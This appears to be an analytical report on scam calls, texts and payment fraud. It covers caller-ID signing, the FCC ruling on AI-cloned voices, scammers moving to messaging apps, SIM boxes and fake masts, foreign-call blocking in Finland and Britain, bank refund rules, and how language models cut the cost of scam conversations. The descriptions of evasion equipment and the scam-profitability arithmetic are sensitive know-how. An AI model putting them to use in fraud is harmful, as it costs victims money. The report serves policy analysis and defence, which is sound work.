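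Since December 2025, phone companies have also had to block calls that display numbers no real caller uses. These include unassigned numbers and lines that a bank or government agency uses only to receive calls. Blocking these calls takes no investigation and should almost never stop a legitimate call. The rule prevents scammers from displaying a bank's inbound-only number, but they can still display an ordinary working number.

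### The cloned voice in New Hampshire

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom had wrongly signed these 3,978 calls with an A, the highest level of caller ID attestation.

Within weeks, on 2 February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on automated calls. Apart from emergency messages, robocalls that use such voices therefore need the same consent as other robocalls, and the caller must identify itself at the start. The FCC, state attorneys general and individuals can all sue. They have to prove only that the voice was artificial and that the recipient had not consented, not that the message was false.

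The ruling makes cases easier to bring, but finding callers and collecting from them is just as hard whether the voice is cloned or recorded. The ruling also probably doesn't cover a single call that imitates a relative's voice, although such a call would still be fraud. The Congressional Research Service considers it unlikely that scammers would use an autodialer for such targeted calls, and says that without one the call would not legally be a robocall.

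In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, or about $250 per call, and to check its customers' information more thoroughly. The FCC based its case on the rules for signing calls, not on the use of AI, so it could have brought the same case if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

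## Where did scammers go when calls and texts became harder to fake?

Displacement is the movement of fraud to another channel, method or target when defenders block one. If scammers replaced every blocked robocall with an equally effective text message, blocking calls would protect nobody. Total losses can show whether this is happening because they include the scams that moved to texts, which call counts leave out.

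Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, while robocalls barely changed. SecureWorld's *52.5B Robocalls in 2025* gives YouMail's totals as 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, and puts the total for each of the past five years between 50 and 55 billion.

Better reporting explains only a small part of the rise in losses. Complaints to the FBI grew 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. The FBI's loss totals also include ransomware and data theft, but fraud made up 85% of the 2025 total.

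The flat call totals don't fit well with the idea that scammers simply abandoned the phone for other channels, because robocalls should then have fallen.

### How scammers first reached their victims

The FTC asks people who report fraud how the scammer contacted them. The 2020 figures below come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2020*, and the 2025 figures from Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, which reproduces the agency's data:

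| First contact | Reports, 2020 | Reports, 2025 | Losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Median loss, 2020 | Median loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 384,000 | 290,000 | $436 million | $1,108 million | $1,170 | $1,835 |
| Text | 335,000 | 411,000 | $86 million | $639 million | $800 | $1,000 |
| Email | 187,000 | 361,000 | $247 million | $569 million | $400 | $415 |
| Website or app | 134,000 | 222,000 | $316 million | $1,116 million | $150 | $169 |
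| Social media | 70,000 | 198,000 | $257 million | $2,053 million | $200 | $300 |

Reports of phone fraud fell by 24%, but the money lost to it rose two and a half times. Losses through other channels grew faster still, so the phone's share of losses with a known contact method fell from 25% to 15%. This looks more like scammers expanding than moving from one channel to another.

Phone scammers also took far more from some victims. The median loss rose by 57%, but the average loss across all phone reports more than tripled, from about $1,140 to $3,800. A few very large losses can raise the average without moving the median much. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official said that reports of losses of $100,000 or more had increased sharply for fraud overall.

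The year-to-year changes are less reliable than the five-year ones. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) shows 247,000 reports of fraud by text in 2024, fewer than in 2020, but the number rose by two-thirds in 2025. One popular scam can change the figures substantially. The FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impersonation to fake messages about unpaid road tolls. The 2025 numbers are also too low, because the agency stopped collecting reports during the government shutdown.

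Smaller samples can show the opposite trend. The National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) found that complaints about scams that began with a phone call fell by 42% in a year, while complaints about those that began on the web rose by 36%. This is weak evidence that scammers moved from calls to the web, because it rests on 1,376 complaints, and the FTC's much larger count of phone fraud reports rose by 2% over the same period.

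### Texts and messaging apps

Automated texts to Americans nearly tripled, from about 7 billion in 2021 to 19 billion in 2024, according to PIRG, a consumer group, as reported by CBS News. CBS attributes the growth to a government crackdown on robocalls, which it says pushed telemarketers and scammers towards texting. The timing fits, since the deadline for signing calls fell in June 2021. But robocalls did not fall by a similar amount, so most of the roughly 12 billion extra texts a year probably added to the calls rather than replacing them. Some of the extra texts were also lawful.

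The PIRG report *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) put the average loss in the first half of 2025 at $1,452 for victims of scam texts and $3,690 for victims of scam calls. At those averages, a scammer who switches from calls to texts needs about two and a half times as many victims to take the same amount. Texting may make that easier, because one person can send many texts and answer only the people who reply.

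Texts also face fewer checks. The Congressional Research Service explains that STIR/SHAKEN covers only voice calls, and that the FCC declined to require authentication for texts because it thought the available methods needed more study. There is no equivalent of the Robocall Mitigation Database for texts. Phone companies must block texts from numbers that should never send any, but that rule doesn't cover iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, the newer standard that is replacing ordinary texts. When an app encrypts messages end to end, only the sender's and recipient's phones can read them, so a filter in the network can't examine their wording.

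Many scammers use these apps for the second stage of a scam. In Japan, victims of phone fraud typically get a call from abroad, and the caller then moves them to a video chat on the messaging app Line. Altwlkany and colleagues report that international calls made up about 70% of Japan's fraud calls in 2024 and 80% in the first half of 2025, when losses were 2.6 times those of a year earlier. Once the conversation moves to an app, the phone company can't analyse it or cut it off.

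Scammers can also move from texts to calls. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that text scams in the Philippines fell in 2025, while scam calls rose 78% in the third quarter.

### Real numbers, SIM boxes and fake masts

Some scammers kept calling but switched to real phone numbers. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office (2026), one of 49 that wrote to the FCC about the problem, said scammers often buy real numbers now that they can't easily spoof them. In a North Carolina case, callers placed more than 17.3 million calls through one phone company in a single day and generally used each number no more than twice, so a blocklist couldn't keep up.

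The American Bankers Association found 12,900 calls illegally displaying the numbers of well-known companies, so the claim about spoofing is too strong. But buying numbers does seem an easy substitute for spoofing. The attorneys general want the FCC to ban number cycling, which means rotating through large stocks of numbers, and to restrict the free trial numbers some companies offer.

A scammer abroad can call from a domestic number by using a SIM box, a machine that holds many SIM cards. The call travels over the internet to the box, which places an ordinary mobile call from inside the country. The recipient sees a real domestic mobile number, and no international gateway handles the call as foreign. Altwlkany and colleagues mention an INTERPOL operation in which South African police arrested 40 people and seized more than 1,000 SIM cards, a seizure INTERPOL linked to a SIM box scheme.

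Using a SIM box costs the scammer more than spoofing did, because somebody has to buy the cards, keep the machine running and replace cards as the mobile company cancels them. The mobile company can also look for the box's calling pattern, since its cards, unlike a person's, may make hundreds of calls from one spot and receive almost none.

Some scammers bypass the phone companies with a portable transmitter, often called an SMS blaster, that imitates a real phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it. The operator can then send those phones a text under any sender name, and phone companies can't filter it because it never crosses their networks. The technique relies on 2G, an old mobile standard in which the phone doesn't check that the network is genuine, so switching off 2G on a phone blocks most of these devices.

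A fake mast reaches only nearby phones, and its operator has to be there with the equipment. In 2025 a London court jailed a man who had driven around the city with one in his car. A scammer who sends emails or makes spoofed calls from another continent does not risk being caught this way.

### Adverts and live callers

People now report losing more money to scams that start on social media than to those that start any other way. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) found that this was true for every age group under 80. Reported losses on Facebook alone were far higher than losses to text scams or to email scams.

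More than 40% of the people who lost money to scams on social media said they had ordered something they saw in an advert. Most never received it. These losses are usually small, which is why the median loss for social media is only $300. Investment scams took $1.1 billion, more than half of the money lost. Many began with an advert or post offering to teach people to invest, and some led to WhatsApp groups where the other "successful investors" were fake.

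Advertising lets scammers reach people without going through call filters. The platform delivers the message like any other ad and lets the buyer choose an audience by age, interests or shopping habits. A robocaller dials numbers more or less blindly, but an advertiser can target people in their sixties who have been reading about retirement savings. Victims also contact the scammer themselves, so the scammer doesn't need a false caller ID.

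Investment fraud cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025 by the FBI's count, an average of roughly $118,500 for each of about 73,000 complaints. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of it. The FBI says organised criminal groups in South-East Asia run most of these schemes and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. The workers find people through texts, social media, adverts and dating apps, then spend a long time winning their trust. Similar operations exist elsewhere. In December 2024 Nigerian authorities arrested 792 people in one raid over suspected cryptocurrency and romance scams.

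Live callers avoid several defences against robocalls. They play no recording for a honeypot to match, and the rules on artificial voices don't apply to them. Robocall totals also exclude them, so phone fraud could grow while those totals stay flat. Live callers would normally be expensive, but scam compounds keep labour costs down by holding people captive.

### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

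Some countries have tried to stop spoofing without signing calls. A call from abroad should rarely display a domestic landline number, so the phone company that brings it into the country can block it without knowing who the caller is. Spoofed mobile numbers are harder to block, because customers travel and call home. The company has to find out whether the customer's phone is abroad, and only the customer's mobile network has that information.

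Finland did both. Traficom, the communications regulator, adopted the rule in May 2022 and applied it to landline numbers from 1 July 2022 and to mobile numbers from 2 October 2023. Two weeks after the mobile rule took effect, Traficom (2023) reported that it was stopping up to 200,000 scam calls a day, about one for every 28 people in the country.

Traficom (2024) reported that technical support scam calls caused losses of about €7.1 million in 2020 and 2021, and that the measures of summer 2022 cut criminals' proceeds to under €600. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Finnish Move Blocks Over 200,000 Scam Calls a Day* gives 2022 as the year of the €600 figure.

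The €600 probably covers only the technical support scam, or only calls with spoofed numbers, not all phone fraud in Finland. Some of the fall may have come before the rule, since the phone company Elisa had begun blocking spoofed calls in 2021. Even so, no figure for call signing in the US shows a comparable fall.

In TelecomDrive's *Call blocking solution from Elisa reveals phone scammers' playbook*, Elisa's security chief recalled that in 2021 scammers kept trying for a couple of weeks before realising that their calls weren't getting through. They have since tried foreign numbers, ringing the same person from several country codes in quick succession. A newer Elisa service was blocking just over 800 of these calls a day. That number can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 200,000, because it covers only Elisa customers who use the service, but people in Finland have an obvious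 reason to ignore an unexpected call from a country where they know nobody.

Britain went more slowly and left more gaps. A call carries two numbers, a network number that identifies the line and a presentation number that the recipient sees. In November 2022 the regulator, Ofcom, told phone companies to block calls from abroad that spoofed a UK network number. Phone companies and others then reported that foreign calls with UK numbers were still a problem. Since 30 January 2025, a further rule has required phone companies to block foreign calls that falsely show a UK landline as the presentation number (Lunn, 2025, *'Spoofed' calls from abroad banned*).

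That still let scammers display UK mobile numbers. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* sets out how companies should handle those calls. In July 2025, Ofcom proposed giving mobile companies 12 months after its final decision in early 2026, so the measures would start in early 2027. ISPreview (2025) quoted Ofcom's warning that scammers might still get UK SIM cards and use them from overseas.

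Ofcom (2025) credited the work so far with blocking a million calls a day. Its surveys ask people whether they have recently received a suspicious call or text:

| Share who received one | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline users, suspicious call | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| Mobile users, suspicious call | 45% | 39% | 32% |
| Mobile users, suspicious text | 74% | 56% | not available |

The call figures for 2021 and 2024 come from The Independent's *Millions of calls from abroad to be blocked under new crackdown*, the text figures from ISPreview (2024), and the 2026 figures from Ofcom (2026). Ofcom used an online panel in 2026, so the last column may not be strictly comparable with the others.

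People received fewer suspicious calls after each rule, and the survey shows no sign that scammers switched to texts. But suspicious texts fell by more than calls between 2021 and 2024, although the blocking rules applied only to calls. Something else was therefore reducing scam texts in Britain, and it may have reduced calls too.

Ofcom also decided against copying the American system in early 2024. It thought call signing had potential, but foreign phone companies don't have to follow British rules, so calls from abroad that display foreign numbers would rarely be fully verified. Commsrisk, a trade site, quotes two further reasons: signing could not by itself distinguish a British traveller calling home from a scammer abroad using a British mobile number, and it would be complex, costly and slow to introduce. Ofcom expected other measures to reduce spoofing sooner.

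The US could not expect the same result from the Finnish rule, because many illegal callers there already place their calls through US phone companies. The US also shares its +1 country code with Canada and much of the Caribbean, which makes it harder to tell domestic numbers from foreign ones at a glance. Blocking calls at the border works best where most scam calls enter from abroad through a few companies.

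### Singapore's register and Australia's centre

Singapore concentrated on texts. A company can send a text under a name instead of a number, and phones group messages by that name, so a scammer's text sent under a bank's name could appear below the bank's real ones. In December 2021 scammers did this to customers of the bank OCBC, and about 790 people lost S$13.7 million. The government set up a register of sender names in March 2022 and made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023. Phones then began showing texts from unregistered names under the heading "Likely-SCAM".

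Singapore's media regulator reported that scam cases involving texts fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, before registration was compulsory. The comparison starts with the quarter of the OCBC attack, so some fall was likely anyway. The register covers only sender names, so it doesn't stop scam texts from ordinary numbers or messages on apps.

Scam losses in Singapore were about S$660 million in 2022 and S$650 million in 2023, then rose to S$1.1 billion in 2024. Even without one cryptocurrency theft of about S$125 million, losses would have risen by about half in 2024. The police have named WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook as common places for scammers to find victims. Singapore is the clearest case of a defence that worked on its own channel while fraud grew elsewhere, although losses might have been higher without the register.

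Australia tried coordination, opening the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 as part of its consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. The centre collects reports from victims, banks, phone companies and online platforms and sends each organisation the details it can act on, but doesn't block messages itself. It also forms temporary teams to deal with particular kinds of scam. The first team concentrated on investment fraud.

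The regulator counted losses of A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, a fall of about a third in two years. (Altwlkany and colleagues give A$3.1 billion as the 2023 figure, but 2023 is when the regulator published it.) The totals cover every contact method, so the fall could not have come from scammers moving from calls to texts or apps.

The centre's share of the fall is less clear. It was open for only half of 2023, phone companies had been blocking scam calls under an industry code since 2020, and banks were tightening checks on payments. Scammers may also have turned to other countries. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion to $16.6 billion over the same two years, but they were already rising before Australia acted.

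### When displacement still helps

Scammers who move to a new route can still do less harm if it costs them more or reaches fewer people. Suppose a million calls cost $10,000 to place, and one conversation in 10,000 ends in a payment of $1,835, so a conversation earns about 18 cents on average. If the calls show a domestic number and 30% of people answer, each conversation costs the scammer about 3 cents. If the calls have to show a foreign number and only 5% answer, each conversation costs 20 cents, and the scam loses money even though nobody has blocked the calls.

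The same arithmetic favours scammers who take more from each victim. At $10,000 a victim, a conversation earns $1 and the scam is still easily profitable. Defences that raise the cost of reaching people may therefore drive out cheap mass scams first and leave the slow, expensive ones. The US figures fit this, since reports of phone fraud have fallen while losses per report have grown much larger. But growing losses to investment schemes that never depended on spoofed calls could produce the same pattern.

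By this test, SIM boxes and fake masts are better for defenders than spoofing, because both need equipment inside the country and a fake mast covers only the area around it. Renting real numbers is barely better, since American robocallers can evidently afford to discard a number after one or two calls. Messaging apps may be worse, because messages cost almost nothing, can come from anywhere and aren't covered by the phone companies' rules.

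It is hardest to tell how much scamming moved to social media adverts. Adverts cost money, but they reach people who are more likely to respond, and reported losses from social media were almost twice those from phone calls in 2025. Some of those losses probably come from scammers who switched from calls and texts, but much of the fraud may have grown anyway as people shopped and invested more online. Finland could help test this, because it blocked spoofed calls early and almost completely. If scammers moved from calls to adverts, social media losses should have grown faster there after 2022 than in similar countries that did not block spoofed calls.

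## Does cutting off the money work better than blocking the messages?

A scammer who gets past every filter still has to collect the money. Researchers first tested whether payments are easier to block than messages by studying spam that advertised drugs, fake designer watches and pirated software. Most of these sellers did deliver something, and they needed a dependable way to take card payments.

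### Three banks behind the spam

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the message to the purchase. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam feeds and from infected computers in their own laboratory. They visited the advertised sites and grouped them by the organisation behind each one. These organisations, called affiliate programs, ran the shops, payments and deliveries, while the spammers were mostly freelance advertisers working on commission.

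The researchers then placed more than 100 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer could see which bank had collected the money for the seller. Records for 76 purchases led to 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods, measured by the volume of spam advertising them (the researchers did not know the sellers' revenue).

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out servers. Getting a new merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, took days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

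Losing an account was also expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. A seller taking in $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back at any time, and could lose it if the bank closed the account.

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing test orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that banks issuing cards to Americans refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could find new banks.

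### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit from a site and report the purchase to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank if it didn't act.

For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 drug programs and 15 software programs over two years. Of these orders, 429 succeeded, and 30 banks handled the payments. The researchers also obtained records of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programs. In nearly every case, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

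Accounts also go out of use for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened next with and without a complaint:

| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which caused delays and lost them money. Overall, they barely raised the share of cases in which the seller could no longer take payments. For drug sellers, that share was 4 of 32 accounts after a complaint, lower than the 18% without one. For software sellers, it was 6 of 16, about twice the share without a complaint.

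These are small numbers, but participants on the sellers' own forums also described a collapse in the software trade. One wrote in late 2011 that all the software programs had closed. A large software company had complained about every program and then about each new account the programs opened, so no bank could expect to keep such a customer for long. Part of the damage was coincidental, because a Latvian bank that several programs used was caught in a banking crisis at about the same time.

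The surviving sellers adapted. Some software sellers kept their bank by dropping the products of the company that had complained. Drug sellers began labelling their transactions as something else, such as groceries, and the mislabelled share rose from about 10% in 2010 to almost 70%. Others screened out test purchases by demanding identity documents, which put off real customers too. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were still going through. Sellers who turned to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

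Closing accounts did more lasting harm to the software sellers than McColo's disconnection did to spammers, since spam returned to its old volume about four months after that takedown. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that undermining the payment systems of illegal services that knock websites offline for a fee also limited what their operators could do.

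### When the victim sends the money

An impersonation scammer doesn't need a merchant account. The victim believes the story and sends a bank transfer, and the bank carries out a genuine instruction from its customer. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud. The other main category, unauthorised fraud, covers payments the customer never approved, such as those made with a stolen card.

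The money usually goes to a mule account, an ordinary bank account whose owner receives and passes on stolen money, sometimes without knowing it is stolen. Mule accounts are much easier to replace than merchant accounts because banks have less reason to investigate someone opening a current account than a business that wants to accept card payments. Britain's Faster Payments system delivers most transfers almost immediately, so a mule can send the money to a second mule before the victim suspects anything. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund. Most effective measures therefore have to act before the money leaves the victim's account.

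Payee-name checks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. If a scammer posing as the tax office gives the details of a mule called J. Smith, the bank warns that the names don't match. The check fails if the victim expects to pay J. Smith, perhaps as a builder or a private seller, or if the scammer has an excuse for the mismatch. Like DMARC for email, it verifies identity but not honesty. The largest British banks began introducing it in 2020 and covered about 90% of transfers, yet losses to authorised fraud reached £583.2 million in 2021. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

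A bank can also delay a suspicious payment and call the customer. Staff call this "breaking the spell", because the victim may be hearing doubts about the story for the first time. But scams are rare. Frontier Economics puts them at £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments since the refund rules began. If a bank delayed 1% of payments by value and caught half the scam money, £58 of every £10,000 delayed would be fraud. More than 99% of the delayed money would be legitimate payments held up unnecessarily.

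Scammers use cryptocurrency to get around several of these controls. They persuade the victim to open an account at a crypto exchange, move money into it and then send the coins on. The name matches at the first step because the customer is paying their own account. The bank never sees the transfer of coins, and nobody can reverse it. Frontier Economics estimates that British losses through payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The estimate scales up answers from 13 firms, and crypto scams were already growing before the refund rules.

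### Who pays for the loss

Until 2024, British banks refunded scam victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members returned 68% of what their customers lost, while most other firms returned 17%. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required all firms to refund eligible victims of domestic transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

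The biggest change was making the receiving firm pay half, since hardly any firm had paid for scam payments that arrived in its accounts. A firm whose mule accounts receive £10 million in eligible scam payments a year can now owe up to £5 million. Firms may deduct up to £100 from a refund and can refuse customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise too careless, but they can do neither if a vulnerability made the customer less able to protect themselves. The rules don't cover payments abroad, to crypto exchanges or to an account the victim controls.

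PSR (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money in eligible claims in the first 18 months, a total of £316 million. The 88% leaves out excluded losses. Across all domestic transfer scams, the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%, according to Frontier Economics. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently.

Other governments have spread the responsibility differently:

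| Place | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | The bank if it failed in its duties, then the phone company if it failed in its own, otherwise the victim | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies or online platforms that failed in their duties | Passed in February 2025, with duties starting sector by sector |
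| EU | Payment firms, mainly when the scammer posed as the victim's own payment firm | Negotiators agreed the text in November 2025, and it applies after formal adoption and a transition period |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing in which a scammer obtains someone's login details and makes payments without their approval. Banks must, among other duties, impose a cooling-off period after a customer sets up a new security token, and phone companies must enforce the register of sender names. The framework leaves out investment and romance scams in which the victim makes the transfer, so it misses much of the fraud that British banks must refund. It began in the last weeks of 2024, too late to explain that year's rise in losses to S$1.1 billion.

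Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires companies to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can reach about A$50 million. It doesn't guarantee refunds, but victims can seek compensation from a company that broke these duties. Australian losses had already fallen by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before Parliament passed the law. The EU rules are too new to have results. Unlike Britain's, they can require an online platform that leaves a fraudulent advert up after being told about it to repay the firm that refunded the victim.

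### Did British fraud fall?

The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the British rules. Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms and counted scams by payment date. It included only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months would be comparable with earlier ones. The monthly value of scams was about 21% lower on average in the first year of the rules than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

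Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, seem to show the opposite. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that authorised fraud totalled £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% and the highest since 2021. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026.

UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, which may be long after the payment. Frontier Economics argues that many of the investment scams in the 2025 total happened before the rules began, because victims can take an average of 18 months to report one. As a rough check, PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* gives authorised losses of £257.5 million for the first half of 2025, including £97.7 million from investment scams, which were up 55%. All other authorised fraud therefore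 fell from about £167 million to £160 million. This 4% fall supports the argument, but it is much smaller than 21%.

Late reporting explains less of the rise in 2026. If the average delay is 18 months, claims closed in the first half of 2026 would typically date from the second half of 2024, when the rules were starting. The 18-month figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, and those cases may take longer than most. According to the PSR, firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rules began and 23% above the average of the previous three quarters. The share of eligible losses refunded was about the same as before, so losses to eligible scams probably rose, and some of the early improvement may not have lasted.

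It is also hard to tell how much of the early fall the rules caused, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that authorised fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024, but the rules covered less than three months of that year. Firms may have been preparing for the rules, or fraud may have been falling anyway.

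The differences between firms are better evidence. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. This is what we would expect if liability pushed the worst firms to act, though firms with unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. In the interviews, one firm said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls, and that its losses were then about half the forecast.

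Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments abroad, which the rules don't cover. After several stable years, losses on these payments rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and handling claims, so the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. That gain shrinks if the rules caused the whole £39 million rise in foreign payments. Even if scams reported late fell in line with the others, adding £18 million to the savings, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the rules produced a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without them.

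### Do refunds make people careless?

Before the rules began, banks warned that guaranteed refunds would encourage false claims and might make customers less careful. Insurance can make people less careful when they know they are taking a risk. But someone who believes they are talking to the police doesn't think they are taking a risk, so a refund rule should hardly affect their decision. It could matter more for a shopper tempted by a suspiciously cheap phone.

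The British data show little sign of either problem so far. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, with the share falling to 2% in early 2026, and only 0.2% as false in the first year. But these figures count only what firms could establish, and several firms told Frontier Economics that they found the carelessness test hard to use or suspected false claims they could not prove. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of care while others rejected none, so the rate depends heavily on the firm's policy.

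The number of scam payments is a better test of whether people became much more careless or dishonest, because it should have risen if they had. It fell from about 39,600 a month before the rules to 34,700 afterwards. It then rose in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as goods that never arrive, where one would expect carelessness and false claims to show up first. Frontier Economics suggests that part of the rise came instead from scammers splitting one large payment into several smaller ones.

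In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, and only about half of victims tried to get their money back. Most customers can't have relied on a guarantee they hadn't heard of, so its effect on their behaviour could still grow as more people learn about it.

### Should banks pay alone?

Making banks liable gives them a reason to invest in preventing fraud, but they can only act at the last step of a scam, the payment. An executive quoted by Payment Expert (2026) said that mandatory refunds had helped victims without reducing fraud. The later evaluation contradicts the claim about fraud, at least for the first year, but the complaint about who pays is harder to dismiss, because under the British rules a social network that sold the scammer an advert and a phone company that carried the call owe nothing.

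UK Finance wants technology companies to contribute to the cost of fraud. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that 66% of authorised fraud cases began on online platforms. City AM reports that those cases caused just over 30% of losses, so the platforms' share depends on whether one counts cases or losses. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost.

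Making platforms liable for scam losses could push them to act, as the new liability pushed receiving banks to look harder for mule accounts. Liability would be harder to assign to platforms, because a bank transfer leaves a record of both accounts, while a victim may have seen an advert, joined a chat group and taken a phone call before paying. The EU's approach is to make a platform pay only if it ignored a warning, which is easier to prove but does not cover adverts that nobody reported in time.

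Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that Britain's PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026, after the evaluation found that victims' chances of a refund still depend on the type of scam and on where they bank.

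## How much does generative AI change a scammer's costs and success?

Email and internet calling cut the cost of reaching people to almost nothing, but persuading them usually still took a person's time. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now carry on much of the conversation. How much this helps scammers depends on what they used to spend on each conversation, and on whether people trust a machine's messages as readily as a person's.

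### What a conversation costs

Bulk email could make money from very few buyers as long as nobody had to talk to them. In spring 2008, a botnet called Storm sent almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy through connections that researchers controlled. The researchers redirected anyone who clicked to a harmless copy of the shop. About 10,500 people visited it and 28 tried to buy something, for a total of about $2,700. Spammers for hire charged almost $80 per million emails, so paying one to send the campaign would have cost about ten times the value of those orders. Storm's owners could presumably profit because they ran the botnet themselves.

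Other scams need a conversation with each victim. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a charge to receive something worth more, which never arrives, and it can take many messages to get that far. If every person who replies costs the scammer one conversation, the scam breaks even when:

share of repliers who pay = cost of a conversation ÷ average payment

If victims pay $500 on average and each conversation takes $20 of labour, a scammer profits only if more than 4% of repliers pay. If a conversation costs $0.50, the threshold drops to 0.1%.

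The $20 buys about 35 minutes of work at the average US wage of early 2024, but almost nine hours at the global average of $2.25 an hour. Scam compounds that hold their workers captive may pay even less. AI therefore saves the most for scammers who would otherwise hire staff or talk to victims themselves.

About four months after ChatGPT's release, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the work of persuading people had always limited scams more than the number of replies to the first email did. They predicted that one scammer with a laptop would run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language.

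### Why scammers wrote implausible letters

Advance-fee emails became a joke because so many promised a fortune from Nigeria, a story that most people recognised at once. Of the emails on one website that collects scams, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Herley (2012) proposed in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that the story's absurdity helped the scammer.

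Sending a scam letter costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a conversation that takes a lot of the scammer's time. Someone who chats for a week and then backs out takes up as much time as someone who pays. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

Under Herley's rule, approaching everyone is profitable only if the share of people who will pay exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the profit from a successful one. This matches the earlier threshold, because G + C is the whole payment. If an attempt takes $20 of work and a success brings in $500, the threshold is 20/(480 + 20), or 4%.

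The table below uses invented numbers to compare two letters, each sent to a million people:

| | Implausible letter | Plausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay $500 | 10 | 30 |
| Result at $20 per conversation | $3,000 profit | $25,000 loss |
| Result at $0.50 per conversation | $4,950 profit | $14,000 profit |

When people do the talking, the plausible letter finds three times as many victims as the implausible one but loses money. It earns nearly three times as much as the implausible letter when a machine does the talking for $0.50. Cheap automated conversation therefore removes the main reason for writing absurd letters, along with a warning sign that protected many people. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, Manish Goregaokar similarly said that people who felt safe because they would never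 fall for the Nigerian prince should expect more sophisticated attempts.

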